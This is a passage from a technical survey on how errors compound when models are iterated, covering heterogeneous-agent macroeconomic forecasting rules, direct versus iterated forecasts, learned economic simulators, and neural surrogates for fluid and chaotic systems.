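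The household simulation has to be accurate too, since an error in the reference series would look like drift in the rule. A common method, published by Eric Young in 2010, tracks the share of households at fixed wealth levels instead of following 10,000 random households. If the levels are 1 and 2 and a group wants to save 1.3, the method moves 70% of the group to 1 and 30% to 2, which keeps the average at 1.3. Rounding everyone down to 1 would lower average capital a little every quarter, and each loss would carry over into the next quarter.

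Den Haan tried the test on four artificial economies in which the true law for capital is known. In two of them, capital also depends on its value two quarters earlier, which the fitted rule omits. In the other two, the persistence of capital changes with the level of capital, while the rule treats that persistence as constant. Capital has a standard deviation of 2.5% in all four.

| What the fitted rule misses | R-squared | Average gap | Largest gap |
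|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier quarter, weight −0.1 | 0.9995 | 0.16% | 0.83% |
| Earlier quarter, weight −0.4 | 0.9940 | 0.67% | 3.34% |
| Changing persistence, lasting shocks | 0.99983 | 0.11% | 1.86% |
| Changing persistence, independent shocks | 0.99981 | 0.12% | 1.83% |

These R-squareds are the lowest from many random samples and the gaps are the smallest, so a typical sample would have a higher R-squared and larger gaps. In the second economy, the largest gap is bigger than the standard deviation of capital. The third economy has a higher R-squared than the first, but its largest gap is more than twice as big.

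The original Krusell-Smith rule passed the new test. Its largest gap was 0.114%, less than a twentieth of the standard deviation of capital. Besides the R-squared, Krusell and Smith had checked forecasts 100 periods ahead, which Den Haan found to be as powerful as the new test. The problem is that researchers commonly report only the R-squared for other models, whose rules may not be as good. Scheidegger's script still uses an R-squared of 0.9999 as part of its stopping condition.

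The rest of the model cannot correct a bad forecasting rule. Whatever the value of B, every household's budget balances, nobody borrows beyond the limit, and simulated capital is the exact sum of what households saved. These conditions keep the simulated economy consistent from quarter to quarter, but households still use the rule's forecasts to make their plans. A household that expects capital to return to normal too quickly will save the wrong amount, even though it stays within its budget. The choice constraints in the Mexican model had the same limitation.

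*The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Moll, 2025) notes that one can treat the rule as a theory of how people with limited abilities forecast, in which case the households' rule differs from the law that capital really follows. On this reading, a poor rule is not the economist's mistake, and the gap in the rollout measures how wrong the households are. The gap still matters, because people who were wrong in the same direction for years would probably notice.

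### When the average stops being enough

Krusell and Smith also tried adding the variance and skewness of wealth to the rule, and the R-squared barely changed. But it was already above 0.9999 and had almost no room to rise, so the rollout result is better evidence for using the average in their economy.

Scheidegger warns that approximate aggregation is a property of this kind of model, not a general theorem. It tends to fail when households hold several kinds of assets, when they differ greatly in how much of an extra dollar they spend, or when many are at their borrowing limit. Even where the average forecasts prices well, it gives little information about the poorest households, whose situation matters for judging a policy.

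In some models the average contains no information. If households can save only by buying bonds, and the number of bonds is fixed at one per household, the average holding is always 1, however unequal the households are. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* that the organisers of a comparison of solution methods published in 2010 had asked teams to solve both the Krusell-Smith model and a bond economy with economy-wide shocks. No team solved the bond economy, and the organisers dropped it.

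### Accuracy tests for neural-network solutions

Newer methods use neural networks, which can take in far more than an average. Most of them test accuracy with *residuals*, the amounts by which the computed solution violates conditions that a correct solution satisfies. In a correct solution, for example, a household cannot gain by saving a dollar more or less, and the amount saved equals the amount borrowed or invested. The calculation starts from a given state and goes one period ahead with the model's exact rules, so a small residual is again evidence of static accuracy.

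Scheidegger reports that a method called DeepHAM, using only the average, cut one such residual in the Krusell-Smith economy by 61.6% compared with the classical solution. The reduction was 68.9% when the network could choose its own summary of the distribution. Extra information about the distribution therefore added little; most of the gain came from solving the households' problem more precisely.

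Schaab and Scheidegger (2026), in *Equilibrium World Models*, found two ways small residuals can mislead. The first is distribution shift. Many solvers check residuals only in the states their own simulation visits, which rarely include disasters. In a model of 8 to 32 countries, a conventional solver had a residual of about 0.003 on its own path and 0.018 after a rare disaster. Adding simulated disasters to the training reduced the post-disaster residual to 0.003.

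The other problem remained after they had added such states. They solved a bond economy with three different summaries of the wealth distribution. All three solutions passed the same test, which required small residuals and a wealth distribution that had stopped changing. Schaab and Scheidegger then compared the long-run distribution with one they had computed independently. A distance of 0 means that the two are identical and 1 that they do not overlap:

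| What the households' decision rule uses | Average residual | Distance from the reference distribution |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 numbers describing the distribution | 0.026 | 0.69 |
| Five statistics, such as the variance and the share at the borrowing limit | 0.0065 | 0.26 |
| Eight numbers chosen by a neural network | 0.016 | 0.13 |

The five statistics gave the smallest residual but twice the distance of the learned summary. The full description did worst, although it left nothing out, probably because the network could not make good use of so many inputs. A long-run distribution results from applying the households' decisions repeatedly, so a small bias in saving can move many households far from where they should be. Schaab and Scheidegger also prove a result that connects one-step residuals to responses over many periods. In that result, the model's stability determines how much the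 errors grow, as L does in the error bound.

Some recent work tests longer horizons. *Bounded Foresight Equilibrium in Large Dynamic Economies with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) reports households' forecast errors one, two and three periods ahead. For households that foresee no economy-wide changes, the errors are 0.40%, 0.67% and 0.92%. These figures include the effects of shocks the households did not expect, so they overstate drift.

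Yang and colleagues removed the fitted rule. Their households base decisions on current prices and learn what to expect from simulated histories, so there is no equation for average capital whose forecasts could drift. To check their solution of the Krusell-Smith model, they started it and an existing neural-network solution from the same wealth distribution, applied the same shocks to both, and compared the paths of capital and consumption. The paths were nearly indistinguishable. This check is close to the 2010 test, except that the reference is itself an approximate solution, so the comparison would miss any error the two share.

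## Forecasting whole economies

The households in the Krusell-Smith model forecast many quarters ahead by repeating a one-quarter rule. A central bank can forecast unemployment two years from now in the same way, by repeating a monthly model 24 times. It can also make a *direct forecast*, using a model fitted to predict unemployment 24 months ahead from today's unemployment. A direct forecast uses no predictions as inputs, so errors cannot feed back.

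When economists compared the two methods on a large set of American data, iterated forecasts were usually more accurate than direct ones, even though direct forecasts may seem better suited to long horizons.

### Wrong models and noisy estimates

Suppose groundwater feeds the lake, so that next week's level depends on the last two weeks:

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + 0.4 x(t−1) + ε(t+1)

A forecaster who overlooks the second week fits a model with only the current level, and the best coefficient is 0.83. Applied ten times, this model predicts that 16% of a deviation remains after ten weeks. A direct ten-week model with the same input gives 45%, the correct average relation between levels ten weeks apart. The iterated forecast has a mean squared error about 10% higher than the direct forecast. Adding the second week to the one-step model makes the iterated forecast the best possible one at every horizon.

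Direct forecasts have noisier estimates than iterated ones. The original lake keeps 95% of its deviation each week, so 36% is left after 20 weeks. With 400 weeks of data, the iterated method estimates one coefficient from 399 pairs of neighbouring weeks, and its estimate of the 36% is typically off by about 12 percentage points. The direct method compares levels 20 weeks apart and is typically off by about 17 points, because 400 weeks contain only 20 non-overlapping 20-week spans.

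The error bound leads to a similar conclusion. *LeapTS* (2026) compares the largest error of a direct model fitted to a given horizon with the error bound for an iterated rollout. If the amplification factor L is above 1, the bound grows so large at long horizons that the direct model's error should easily fall below it. If L is below 1, the bound stays small, and a direct model fitted to little data could well have a larger error.

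In *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, Green, Day and colleagues (2025) question the usual view that iterated forecasts are more biased than direct ones. They prove that for a linear model with two lags (past values used as inputs), any direct two-step forecast can be produced by applying some one-step model twice. But fitting to one-step errors may not select that model. In the groundwater example, applying a coefficient of 0.92 ten times gives the correct 45%, but its one-step error is 2.6% higher than that of 0.83, so a one-step fit selects 0.83 instead. A forecaster can find 0.92 by fitting the one-step model to minimize its error ten weeks ahead.

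Green and colleagues show that the bias for nonlinear models can favour either method. They trained very small neural networks to predict electricity transformer data two steps ahead. The iterated networks had lower average errors, but their results varied more between runs.

Errors in the data favour direct forecasts. If the lake's gauge has a typical error of 1 centimetre, a regression of each reading on the previous one gives a coefficient of about 0.87 instead of 0.95, because part of each reading is noise that does not persist. Repeating the one-week forecast 20 times then leaves only 6% of a deviation. A direct regression over 20 weeks gives 33%, close to the true 36%, because the noise lowers the estimate only once.

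### 170 American series

Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tested both methods on 170 monthly series for the US economy from 1959 to 2002, including output, employment, construction, interest rates and prices. Until then, theorists had tended to recommend direct forecasts, because a simple one-step model of an economic series is unlikely to be exactly right.

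The economists forecast each series 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead from its own past values. They used four lags, twelve lags, or a number chosen by one of two statistical criteria. For most series the forecasts began in 1979. The test used a rolling origin, so each month the economists re-estimated every model using only the data up to that month.

The table gives the mean squared error of the direct forecast divided by that of the iterated forecast, averaged over the series. Values above 1 favour iteration.

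| Series | Lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 170 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| All 170 | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Prices, wages and money (35) | 4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money (35) | 12 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| The other 135 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| The other 135 | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

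Most of the differences between iterated and direct forecasts are small, but iterated forecasts do relatively better as the horizon grows, which is the opposite of what one would expect if compounding were the main problem. Among all eight combinations of method and lag choice, an iterated forecast was the most accurate for 70% of the series at 3 months and 81% at 24 months, while a direct forecast was the most accurate for 33% and 22%, with ties counted for both. Individual series varied much more than the averages. With twelve lags and a horizon of 24 months, the direct forecast's error was at least 29% larger than the iterated forecast's for a tenth of the series and at least 7% smaller for another tenth.

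Prices, wages and money are the exception, because direct forecasts beat iterated ones there, but only when the models use four lags. Marcellino and colleagues found that in several of these series, the best forecast depends on many past months. The same is true of a persistent series with noisy measurements, because estimating its underlying level requires averaging many readings. A one-step model with few lags leaves out most of those months, and iterating it compounds the error. With twelve lags, the direct forecast's 13% advantage at twelve months disappears. Marcellino and colleagues concluded that the direct method's protection against a wrong model did not make up for its noisier estimates.

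Tests on 2,000 randomly chosen pairs of series, with both series as inputs, gave similar results. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann reach a compatible conclusion from theory and simulated data in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*. They find that iterated forecasts do better with small samples and long horizons, where noisy estimates matter most, while direct forecasts may do better when the model has the wrong dynamics.

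This is good evidence that iteration is not always the weak choice, but the conditions favoured it. The longest horizon was 24 steps, and the models were linear with one or two variables. The economists modelled most series as monthly changes, which persist much less than levels, so errors in the predicted changes probably faded quickly. A learned simulation of many variables over hundreds of steps has none of these advantages.

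Direct forecasts may also cope better with sudden changes in policy. *Ensembled Direct Multi-Step forecasting methodology with comparison on macroeconomic and financial data* (2025) argues that they do, because they don't pass outdated information from one predicted input to the next. But a direct model takes longer to learn about a change. If a new policy begins in January, a one-month model has an example of it by February, while a 24-month model gets its first example entirely under the new policy after two years.

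### Forecasting models trained on many series

Some newer methods lie between the two. *To See Far, Look Close* (2026) proposes predicting several periods directly as a block, then repeating the model for each later block. To forecast 24 months in blocks of six, the model feeds its output back three times instead of 23. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) describes a single model that produces all the periods at once. Unlike separate direct models, it preserves the dependence between one forecast month and the next.

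*MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) presents a model that uses its own predictions as inputs for later ones but learns from its errors at every horizon. The model was trained on about ten million artificial series and then on series simulated from standard economic models. The economic models were refitted each month to the data available at the time, so the network could not learn from later revisions. It was tested on 123 monthly US series from 1999 to 2024, excluding the first half of 2020.

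The next table gives each model's error relative to a simple one-lag model, as a median over the series. Lower values are better. The vector autoregression predicts many variables from their joint past, and economists normally iterate it. The factor model summarizes many series in a few common factors and uses a separate direct regression for each horizon. Chronos-2 is a general forecasting model trained on many kinds of series.

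| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector autoregression | 0.991 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
| Direct factor model | 0.979 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

The direct factor model did better than the vector autoregression, and its lead was slightly larger at twelve months than at one. The two models differ in more than how they make long-range forecasts, so the comparison is only weak evidence for direct forecasting. MACROCAST was the most accurate at twelve months, although its typical error was only 0.5% lower than the one-lag model's. Its advantage was larger for employment, where its error was 25% lower at one month and 10% lower at twelve.

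Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, produces the whole forecast in one pass, so it avoids feedback entirely at these horizons. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, compared it with classical methods, including ARIMA, a family of linear models that forecast by iteration. They first used artificial series from nine known processes and divided each method's error by that of the best method for the same kind of series. Leaving out one process, in which growth levels off, the worst ratios were:

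| Steps ahead | TimesFM-3 | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 1.31 | 2.11 |
| 13–24 | 1.39 | 1.60 |
| 25–48 | 1.80 | 1.41 |

TimesFM-3 did worse on the omitted process. After the series had settled near 200, it predicted a fall to 128 by step 48, and its average error was more than three times that of ARIMA. A model can therefore make large errors at long horizons without feeding any error back in as input.

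Ebrahim and colleagues also tested the methods on 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the period covered by TimesFM-3's documented training data. ARIMA had a slightly lower average error than TimesFM-3 (0.540 against 0.607 on a common scale), but the difference was not statistically significant. On present evidence, neither a large modern model nor direct forecasting has made iterated linear models obsolete for economic data.

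### Households learned from surveys

Forecasts of separate series cannot show how an economy would respond to a new tax, so economists also simulate whole economies with structural models. If the theory behind a model is right, the simulation repeats the correct one-step rule, but economists still have to estimate the rule's parameters.

McDonald and Shalizi (2022), in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, tested a standard structural model of the American economy, published by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters in 2007. They generated artificial data from the model and then fitted the same model to those data. Even with centuries of data, the parameter estimates were poor and the model could not forecast. They also swapped the real data series, for instance entering hours worked as inflation. The swaps often worsened the fit only slightly and in many cases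 improved it, which casts doubt on whether the model captures the economy's structure.

In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) use neural networks for household decisions and economic equations for the rest of the economy. They considered the whole economy too difficult to learn from data, because few datasets record households, firms and markets together over time. In the equations, firms produce goods from capital and labour, a bank lends out savings, and the government taxes and borrows. Each year's capital is last year's capital, minus wear, plus new investment.

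The networks learn to imitate households in the Consumer Expenditure Survey, which repeatedly interviews American households about their spending and work. Mi and colleagues trained them on data from 2014 to 2018 and tested them on data from 2020 to 2024. Each network uses a household's past spending or working hours, its characteristics, and changes in its circumstances to predict how much its spending or hours will change. Training penalizes both errors for individual households and differences between the predicted and actual distributions within groups. The second penalty addresses the problem in Chen's simulation, where the predicted incomes probably varied too little.

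In the next table, errors are in standard deviations, so predicting the average for every household would score 1. Overlap is the share of the predicted and actual distributions that coincides, so 100% means they are identical.

| | Error in level | Error in change | Overlap of levels | Overlap of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 0.55 | 0.88 | 94.9% | 90.9% |
| Hours worked | 0.52 | 0.94 | 78.0% | 73.3% |

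Measured in dollars or hours, the errors in levels are the same as the errors in changes, because the network starts from the household's observed earlier spending and can only get the change wrong. The scores for levels look much better because spending varies more between households than it does over time for one household. A forecast of no change would score about 0.62 on the level of consumption (0.55 divided by 0.88), against the network's 0.55, and about 0.55 on hours, against the network's 0.52. The networks explain about 22% of the variance in consumption changes and 11% of the variance in hours changes.

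The 94.9% overlap describes the population as a whole, so it would stay the same if the network swapped the predictions for a rich and a poor household. This matters less for predicting national consumption, which depends on the total. But the test supplies every household's observed starting point, so it measures static accuracy and does not show whether the distribution stays realistic after ten simulated years.

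Two of the network's errors could matter in a long simulation. About 24% of people in the hours data reported no work, while its predictions implied only 7%. Among households whose income fell, the predicted median drop in consumption was more than twice the actual one (0.078 against 0.032). In a simulated recession, this second error would make consumption fall too far.

### Calibration on whole paths

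Mi and colleagues then kept the household networks fixed and chose the parameters of the economic equations, such as how much output depends on capital. Todd and Wolpin had fitted their model one year at a time. Mi and colleagues instead started a simulation from the observed state of 2014, ran it to 2019 without correction, and compared the whole path with the real one, which penalizes drift directly.

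The comparison covers both yearly growth and the level reached since 2014. Suppose a simulated economy grows half a percentage point too slowly every year. Its growth error is always 0.5, but after five years its level is 2.5% too low. The measure of fit, or loss, combines the two errors:

loss = √(λ × growth error² + (1 − λ) × level error²)

The weight λ sets the balance between them, and the economists divide each variable's errors by its normal variation over the five years.

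They could not calculate how the loss responds to small changes in the parameters, so they searched by trial. They ran 267 simulations with parameters spread over the possible range, fitted a smooth surface to the resulting losses, and used it to choose 245 more. The best parameters came from the 507th simulation, and eight ten-year test runs with those parameters also stayed stable.

| Test | Loss before | Loss after | Improvement |
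|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019, simulations used in the search | 1.87 | 1.03 | 45% |
| 2015–2019, new random draws | 1.96 | 1.31 | 33% |
| 2020–2025 | 4.45 | 3.70 | 17% |

Part of the improvement came from fitting the particular random draws used in the search, and more of it disappeared after 2019. The loss of 1.03 is also large, since guessing each variable's actual average over the five years every year would score about 1 on both growth and levels. Training on rollouts removes the mismatch between one-step fitting and long simulation, but five years of one country's history are too little data to determine the parameters well.

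### One path or yearly restarts

The fixed-origin forecast is a single uninterrupted path from 2014 to 2025, with the parameters fitted to 2015–2019. For comparison, Mi and colleagues ran a model that Mark Gertler published in 1999 to study government debt in an economy of workers and retirees. That benchmark path ends in 2024, so the table shows root mean squared errors for 2020 to 2024, in percentage points for growth and approximately in percent for levels.

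| | Level, new model | Level, benchmark | Growth, new model | Growth, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2.45 | 3.69 | 2.71 | 2.66 |
| Consumption | 7.27 | 30.23 | 3.82 | 3.65 |
| Capital | 0.65 | 3.21 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Return on capital | 2.01 | 17.41 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Government debt relative to output | 11.87 | 21.93 | 8.92 | 8.70 |

The new model predicted the levels of all five variables more accurately than the benchmark, but it was clearly better at predicting growth only for capital. For consumption, the two models had nearly the same growth error, but the benchmark's level error was four times the new model's. Yearly growth scores, like one-step tests, cannot detect that a level has been wrong for years.

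The errors in output growth are also no smaller than those of a very simple forecast. US output fell by about 2% in 2020 and rose by about 6% in 2021, then grew by between 2.5% and 3% a year. A forecast of steady 2.5% growth would have had an error of about 2.6 points. The accurate path for capital is less impressive than it looks, because capital changes slowly. This also makes errors in capital last. If 6% of capital wears out each year, about half of any error remains after eleven years.

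The distribution of wealth drifted much further than the totals. The new model's estimate of the share of wealth held by people aged 65 and over was typically wrong by a factor of about three. Part of this error may come from the reference series, since the official statistics do not report that age group separately. But households in this model can save, unlike the Mexican families in Todd and Wolpin's model, so errors in income and spending can build up as spurious wealth.

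In the rolling-origin forecasts, the economists restarted the model from the observed state each year and, from 2020, refitted its parameters to the previous five years. The one-year forecasts for 2024 were within 0.8% of actual output, consumption and capital. These errors are much smaller than the typical fixed-origin errors for output and consumption, as expected after a restart. Errors this small are also easy to achieve over one year. Output grew by about 2.8% in 2024, so adding 2.5% to the 2023 figure would have come within 0.3%.

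The restarted model had lower errors than the benchmark for capital and the level of consumption at every horizon up to five years. For output, its errors were lower on both growth and levels only at horizons of two years or more. These results are based on only six years of outcomes, two of which the pandemic dominated. Mi and colleagues did not compare the model with a simple iterated regression like those of Marcellino and colleagues, so their results can't show whether its economic structure improves on a purely statistical forecast.

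Both models missed the fall in output in 2020. This error is not drift, because even a perfect model of the economy could not have predicted a pandemic from data for 2014 or 2019. The restarts could not correct it either, because the 2020 figures became available only in time to improve the forecast for 2021.

To test how the new model responds to such a shock, the economists cut the hours people worked in the simulation in 2020 to 92% of what they had planned. Output fell by 3.3% and consumption by 4.4%. When the restriction ended in 2021, hours rose by 5.3% and output by 5.2%, close to the actual increases of 5.2% and 6.1%. Consumption rose by only 3.1%, against 8.5% in reality. Because the size of the cut was hypothetical, the match in 2021 is better evidence about the direction of the recovery than about its size.

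The two models also predict different effects of government borrowing. Mi and colleagues simulated a government that borrows heavily early on, raising its debt to 180% of output in 2018 instead of 105%. Consumption rises at first in both models. In Gertler's model, capital then falls by 1.5% and output by 0.5%, while in the new model capital does not change and output rises by 0.1%. Because this policy never happened, even a perfect forecast record for 2020 to 2025 would not prove which prediction is right.

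## Learned simulators of fluids and other physical systems

Engineers who simulate the air around a wing usually know the rule that carries their system from one step to the next, unlike economists, who have to estimate theirs. The equations of fluid motion date from the nineteenth century, but solving them takes a lot of computation. The program that does this, called a solver, divides space into cells and time into short steps, and both have to be small enough to capture the smallest eddies that matter. Halving the cell width in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells and usually requires shorter time steps too.

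A *surrogate* is a neural network that replaces the solver. Engineers run the solver, save the fields it produces (such as the velocity and pressure in every cell), and train the network to predict each saved field from the one before. One network step can cover thousands of solver steps. Duraisamy (2026), in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, notes that papers often advertise thousandfold speed-ups, and that many of them compare the network with a weak conventional method. Surrogates are a good choice for steady flows around many similar shapes, because the designer can train the network once and use it many times. A surrogate for a flow that changes over time has to use its own output as the input for the next step.

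### A benchmark at two horizons

Some recent surrogates learn from simulations of many physical systems before engineers fine-tune them on a few simulations of the system they care about. In *Beyond Local Accuracy*, Park, Koric and colleagues (2026) tested how well the benefit of this pretraining lasts during a rollout. They compared four pretrained models (DPOT, GPhyT, Poseidon and Walrus) with two trained from scratch (FNO and DeepONet) on six systems simulated in two dimensions. Four were flows past a cylinder, a controlled cylinder, an airfoil and a structure that interacts with the fluid, and the other two were a chemical reaction with diffusion and a general incompressible fluid. The researchers trained every model on four amounts of data per system, from a single simulation to 32 or 64, for 144 trained models in all. A seventh dataset had simulations too short for a long rollout.

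The error measure is the root mean squared error of a field divided by the field's standard deviation across space. A prediction that gives every cell the field's average value scores about 1. Park and colleagues averaged this error over a short window of 11 frames and over the full rollout, which was 91 frames for five systems and 46 for the sixth.

The error was larger over the full rollout than over the short window for 140 of the 144 models, and the median increase was a factor of 2.04. Over the short window, 104 models had errors below 1, but 51 of these had errors of 1 or above over the full rollout, and no model moved the other way. Twelve models had errors above 10, and the worst reached about a trillion. In 104 of the 360 pairs of models compared on the same system and amount of data, the model that was better over the short window was worse over the full rollout.

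The next table gives the short and full errors of four models on three systems, with 64 training simulations:

| Model | Cylinder | Controlled cylinder | Reaction with diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNO | 0.004 / 0.015 | 0.277 / 1.087 | 0.210 / 0.411 |
| DPOT | 0.039 / 0.500 | 0.068 / 0.616 | 0.023 / 0.030 |
| GPhyT | 0.005 / 0.691 | 0.065 / 1.023 | 0.030 / 0.063 |
| Walrus | 0.036 / 0.568 | 0.077 / 0.820 | 0.026 / 0.061 |

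On the plain cylinder, FNO and GPhyT had almost the same error over 11 frames, but over 91 frames GPhyT's error was more than 40 times FNO's. DPOT's error on the chemical reaction hardly grew.

Some of the 104 reversals involve near ties, like the one between GPhyT and DPOT on the controlled cylinder. Rankings over the short window were still informative, since the best model stayed the best in 18 of 24 cases. The short window is a rollout of 11 frames, so the benchmark does not measure how well a one-step score predicts the full result. No model crossed back below 1, which is unsurprising because the full window includes the short one and errors tend to grow.

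Training procedures may contribute to the problem. For five of the six models, the standard procedure keeps the version of the network with the lowest one-step validation error. Walrus's procedure uses short-rollout error instead, and Walrus had the lowest full-rollout error in 16 of the 24 cases. Its error still grew by a median factor of 2.70. A growth factor is hard to interpret alone, though. A seventh model, VICON, which Park and colleagues did not fine-tune, had a factor of only 1.38 because its short-window errors were already between 0.77 and 0.99.

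### Two fluids in porous rock

*PoreML* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares five networks on three-dimensional simulations of two fluids that do not mix, such as carbon dioxide and salt water, moving through pores a few micrometres wide. The networks learned to predict the next saved frame, which in most of the simulations was 5,000 solver steps ahead. Over one step, two networks that treat the volume as a grid (UNet3D and P3D) had the lowest error in 16 of 24 comparisons. After 64 steps, another network, AB-UPT, located the fluids most accurately in all four applications, though its lead was tiny in one of them (0.284 against 0.285).

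An average error over cells can also miss the event an engineer cares about. When water flows back into rock that holds carbon dioxide, it pinches the gas into separate blobs that cannot escape, which helps to keep the gas underground. Each pinch changes only a few cells, so the study also compared a measure of how the fluid is connected, which is the number of separate pieces minus the number of loops plus the number of enclosed cavities. In the simulations of one fluid draining another from rock, UNet3D predicted this measure best of the five networks over one step but ranked fourth after 64 steps, while AB-UPT rose from last to second. After 64 steps, the median error was 3.6 per 100,000 cells of fluid, while the true values were only between 1 and 9, so the predictions were largely wrong about which parts of the fluid were connected.

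### Chaos and long-run statistics

A system is chaotic if small differences between two starting states grow exponentially. Schreiber, in *Interdisciplinary application of nonlinear time series methods*, points out that errors in the starting state and errors in the model both grow in such a system, so a forecaster has to keep correcting them. A small difference grows by a factor of e^(λt) in time t, where λ is the growth rate, called the Lyapunov exponent. In one Lyapunov time, 1/λ, the difference grows by a factor of about 2.7.

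Small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. An error of one millionth reaches a size of 1 after 13.8 Lyapunov times, and an error of one billionth after 20.7, so measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely makes the forecast last only 50% longer.

Chaos also sets a minimum for the amplification factor L. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) gives this minimum as e^(λΔt) for a time step of Δt. Training on rollouts can reduce L with some loss of one-step accuracy, but a model with an L below the minimum cannot reproduce the chaos of the real system.

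Errors in a learned simulator can grow faster than chaos alone would cause. Duraisamy trained surrogates on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a common one-dimensional chaotic test case, and their errors typically grew a few times faster than the equation's Lyapunov exponent implies. If errors grow three times as fast, the surrogate departs from the true path in a third of the time. The extra growth is drift, because a perfect model started from a slightly wrong state would not have it.

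A simulation that can no longer follow a system's exact path can still be useful if it behaves like the real system. Chaotic systems that lose energy through friction settle into a limited set of states, called an attractor. For many of them, nearly every starting point leads to the same long-run averages. Yang and Xue (2026), in *Autoregressive One-Step Generative Modeling for Dynamical System Forecasting*, therefore use point-by-point errors only for the early part of a turbulent rollout and judge the long run by the energy at each scale, the total energy of the turbulence and the speed of mixing.

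A model can lose the true path of a chaotic system and still reproduce its long-term statistics. *A Hybridizable Neural Time Integrator for Stable Autoregressive Forecasting* (2026) describes a model that lost the true path after about one Lyapunov time but stayed on the correct attractor for hundreds. *Rollout Scheduling for Chaotic Neural ODEs* (2026) reports tests lasting 200 Lyapunov times. Models of the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables and a Lyapunov exponent of 0.907, stayed bounded and mostly reproduced the exponent to within about 0.02. But some that had trained on very short stretches of data settled on a different attractor, with exponents that were wrong by 1.2 to 1.6. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, most versions followed the true path for about two Lyapunov times on average, but all 195 rollouts grew far beyond the range of the real system within 200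 Lyapunov times.

Duraisamy notes that a surrogate can reproduce the long-run averages of a chaotic system and still have no skill at predicting what the system will do next. Such a model could estimate the average load on a wing but could not predict when a particular gust will hit it.

### The loss of fine detail

A field is a sum of waves of different lengths, and its energy spectrum gives the energy at each length. In a turbulent flow, the energy of waves that fit k times into the domain falls roughly as k^(−5/3). Suppose the flow has waves from k = 1 to k = 10,000, and a surrogate drops all those above 1,000. The dropped waves hold only 0.8% of the energy, so losing them adds little to the squared error in velocity. But the energy a flow loses to internal friction depends on how sharply the velocity varies from place to place. Each wave contributes to that loss in proportion to k² times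 its energy, so the dropped waves account for 95% of it.

Neural networks tend to make this kind of error because they learn smooth patterns first, a tendency called *spectral bias*. Duraisamy trained a network on the sum of four waves of equal height, with 1, 3, 7 and 15 cycles. The finest wave took 158 times as many training iterations to learn as the coarsest. Some networks also discard fine waves by design. For example, the Fourier neural operator (FNO) keeps only waves up to a fixed wavenumber k.

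The data can cause smoothing as well. If engineers train a network on coarse fields, many different fine flows fit the same input, and a network that minimizes squared error predicts the average of their futures, which is smoother than the real flows. Chen's simulation of families had a similar problem, because predicted incomes vary less than real ones.

In a rollout, any detail missing from one prediction is also missing from the next input. Large eddies in a turbulent flow keep breaking into smaller ones, until friction turns the motion of the smallest into heat. A surrogate that gets the small eddies wrong also gets this transfer of energy wrong, and the error eventually reaches the large eddies. The fine scales can contain too much energy as well as too little. In Duraisamy's tests on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the energy in the finest waves was wrong by tens of millions of times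 its true value or more. The ratio is inflated because the true energy there is almost zero, but Duraisamy found that the spurious waves also showed up in the rollout's overall statistics.

Squared error hides these failures, so *Tadpole* (2026) scores rollouts separately at each scale. *Model-Agnostic Knowledge Guided Correction for Improved Neural Surrogate Rollout* (2025) compared a network trained on several steps with one trained on single steps. The network trained on several steps had a reasonably low squared error, but all its predictions looked smoothed.

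That study reduced the error across 200 test flows by bringing the solver back during the rollout. Duraisamy recommends the same approach because the solver regenerates the fine waves that the network suppresses. If a network step takes a thousandth as long as a solver step, alternating 90 network steps with 10 solver steps is still about ten times faster than using the solver throughout. But the solver starts from the network's last field instead of an observation. It can therefore repair the fine detail, but unlike a rolling-origin restart, it cannot return a chaotic flow to its true path.

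### Conservation laws as constraints

Physical systems also obey exact conservation laws. For example, the total mass and electric charge of the gas in a closed box never change. A network that predicts the next state directly can violate these laws slightly at every step, and because nothing corrects the totals, a constant bias accumulates.

Wang, Wei and Ling (2026), in *Conservative Discrete Structure Stabilizes Autoregressive Rollouts*, tested a model that cannot break conservation laws. They simulated a plasma, a gas of electrons and ions, along a line of 16 cells between two walls. The particles spread out and drift in an electric field that depends on their positions. Small errors in density therefore change the field, which then moves the particles wrongly.

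Their model, Conservative FluxNet, calculates the flow of particles between neighbouring cells with the known equations and uses a network only to correct that flow. For each type of particle, the new density of a cell is

new density = old density − (Δt/Δx) × (flow out on the right − flow in on the left)

where Δx is the cell width. Whatever leaves one cell enters the next. If two cells each hold 1.00 and the model moves 0.03 when it should move 0.02, they end up with 0.97 and 1.03, which is wrong but still adds up to 2.00. The model also scales down any flow that would take more particles from a cell than it holds, so densities stay positive. It then recalculates the electric field from the new densities.

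The comparison was a network that predicts the next densities and the electric potential directly. Wang, Wei and Ling also tried three repairs to it. All errors in this table are mean squares, and the rollouts lasted 128 steps:

| Model | One-step error | Rollout error | Error in total charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative FluxNet | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
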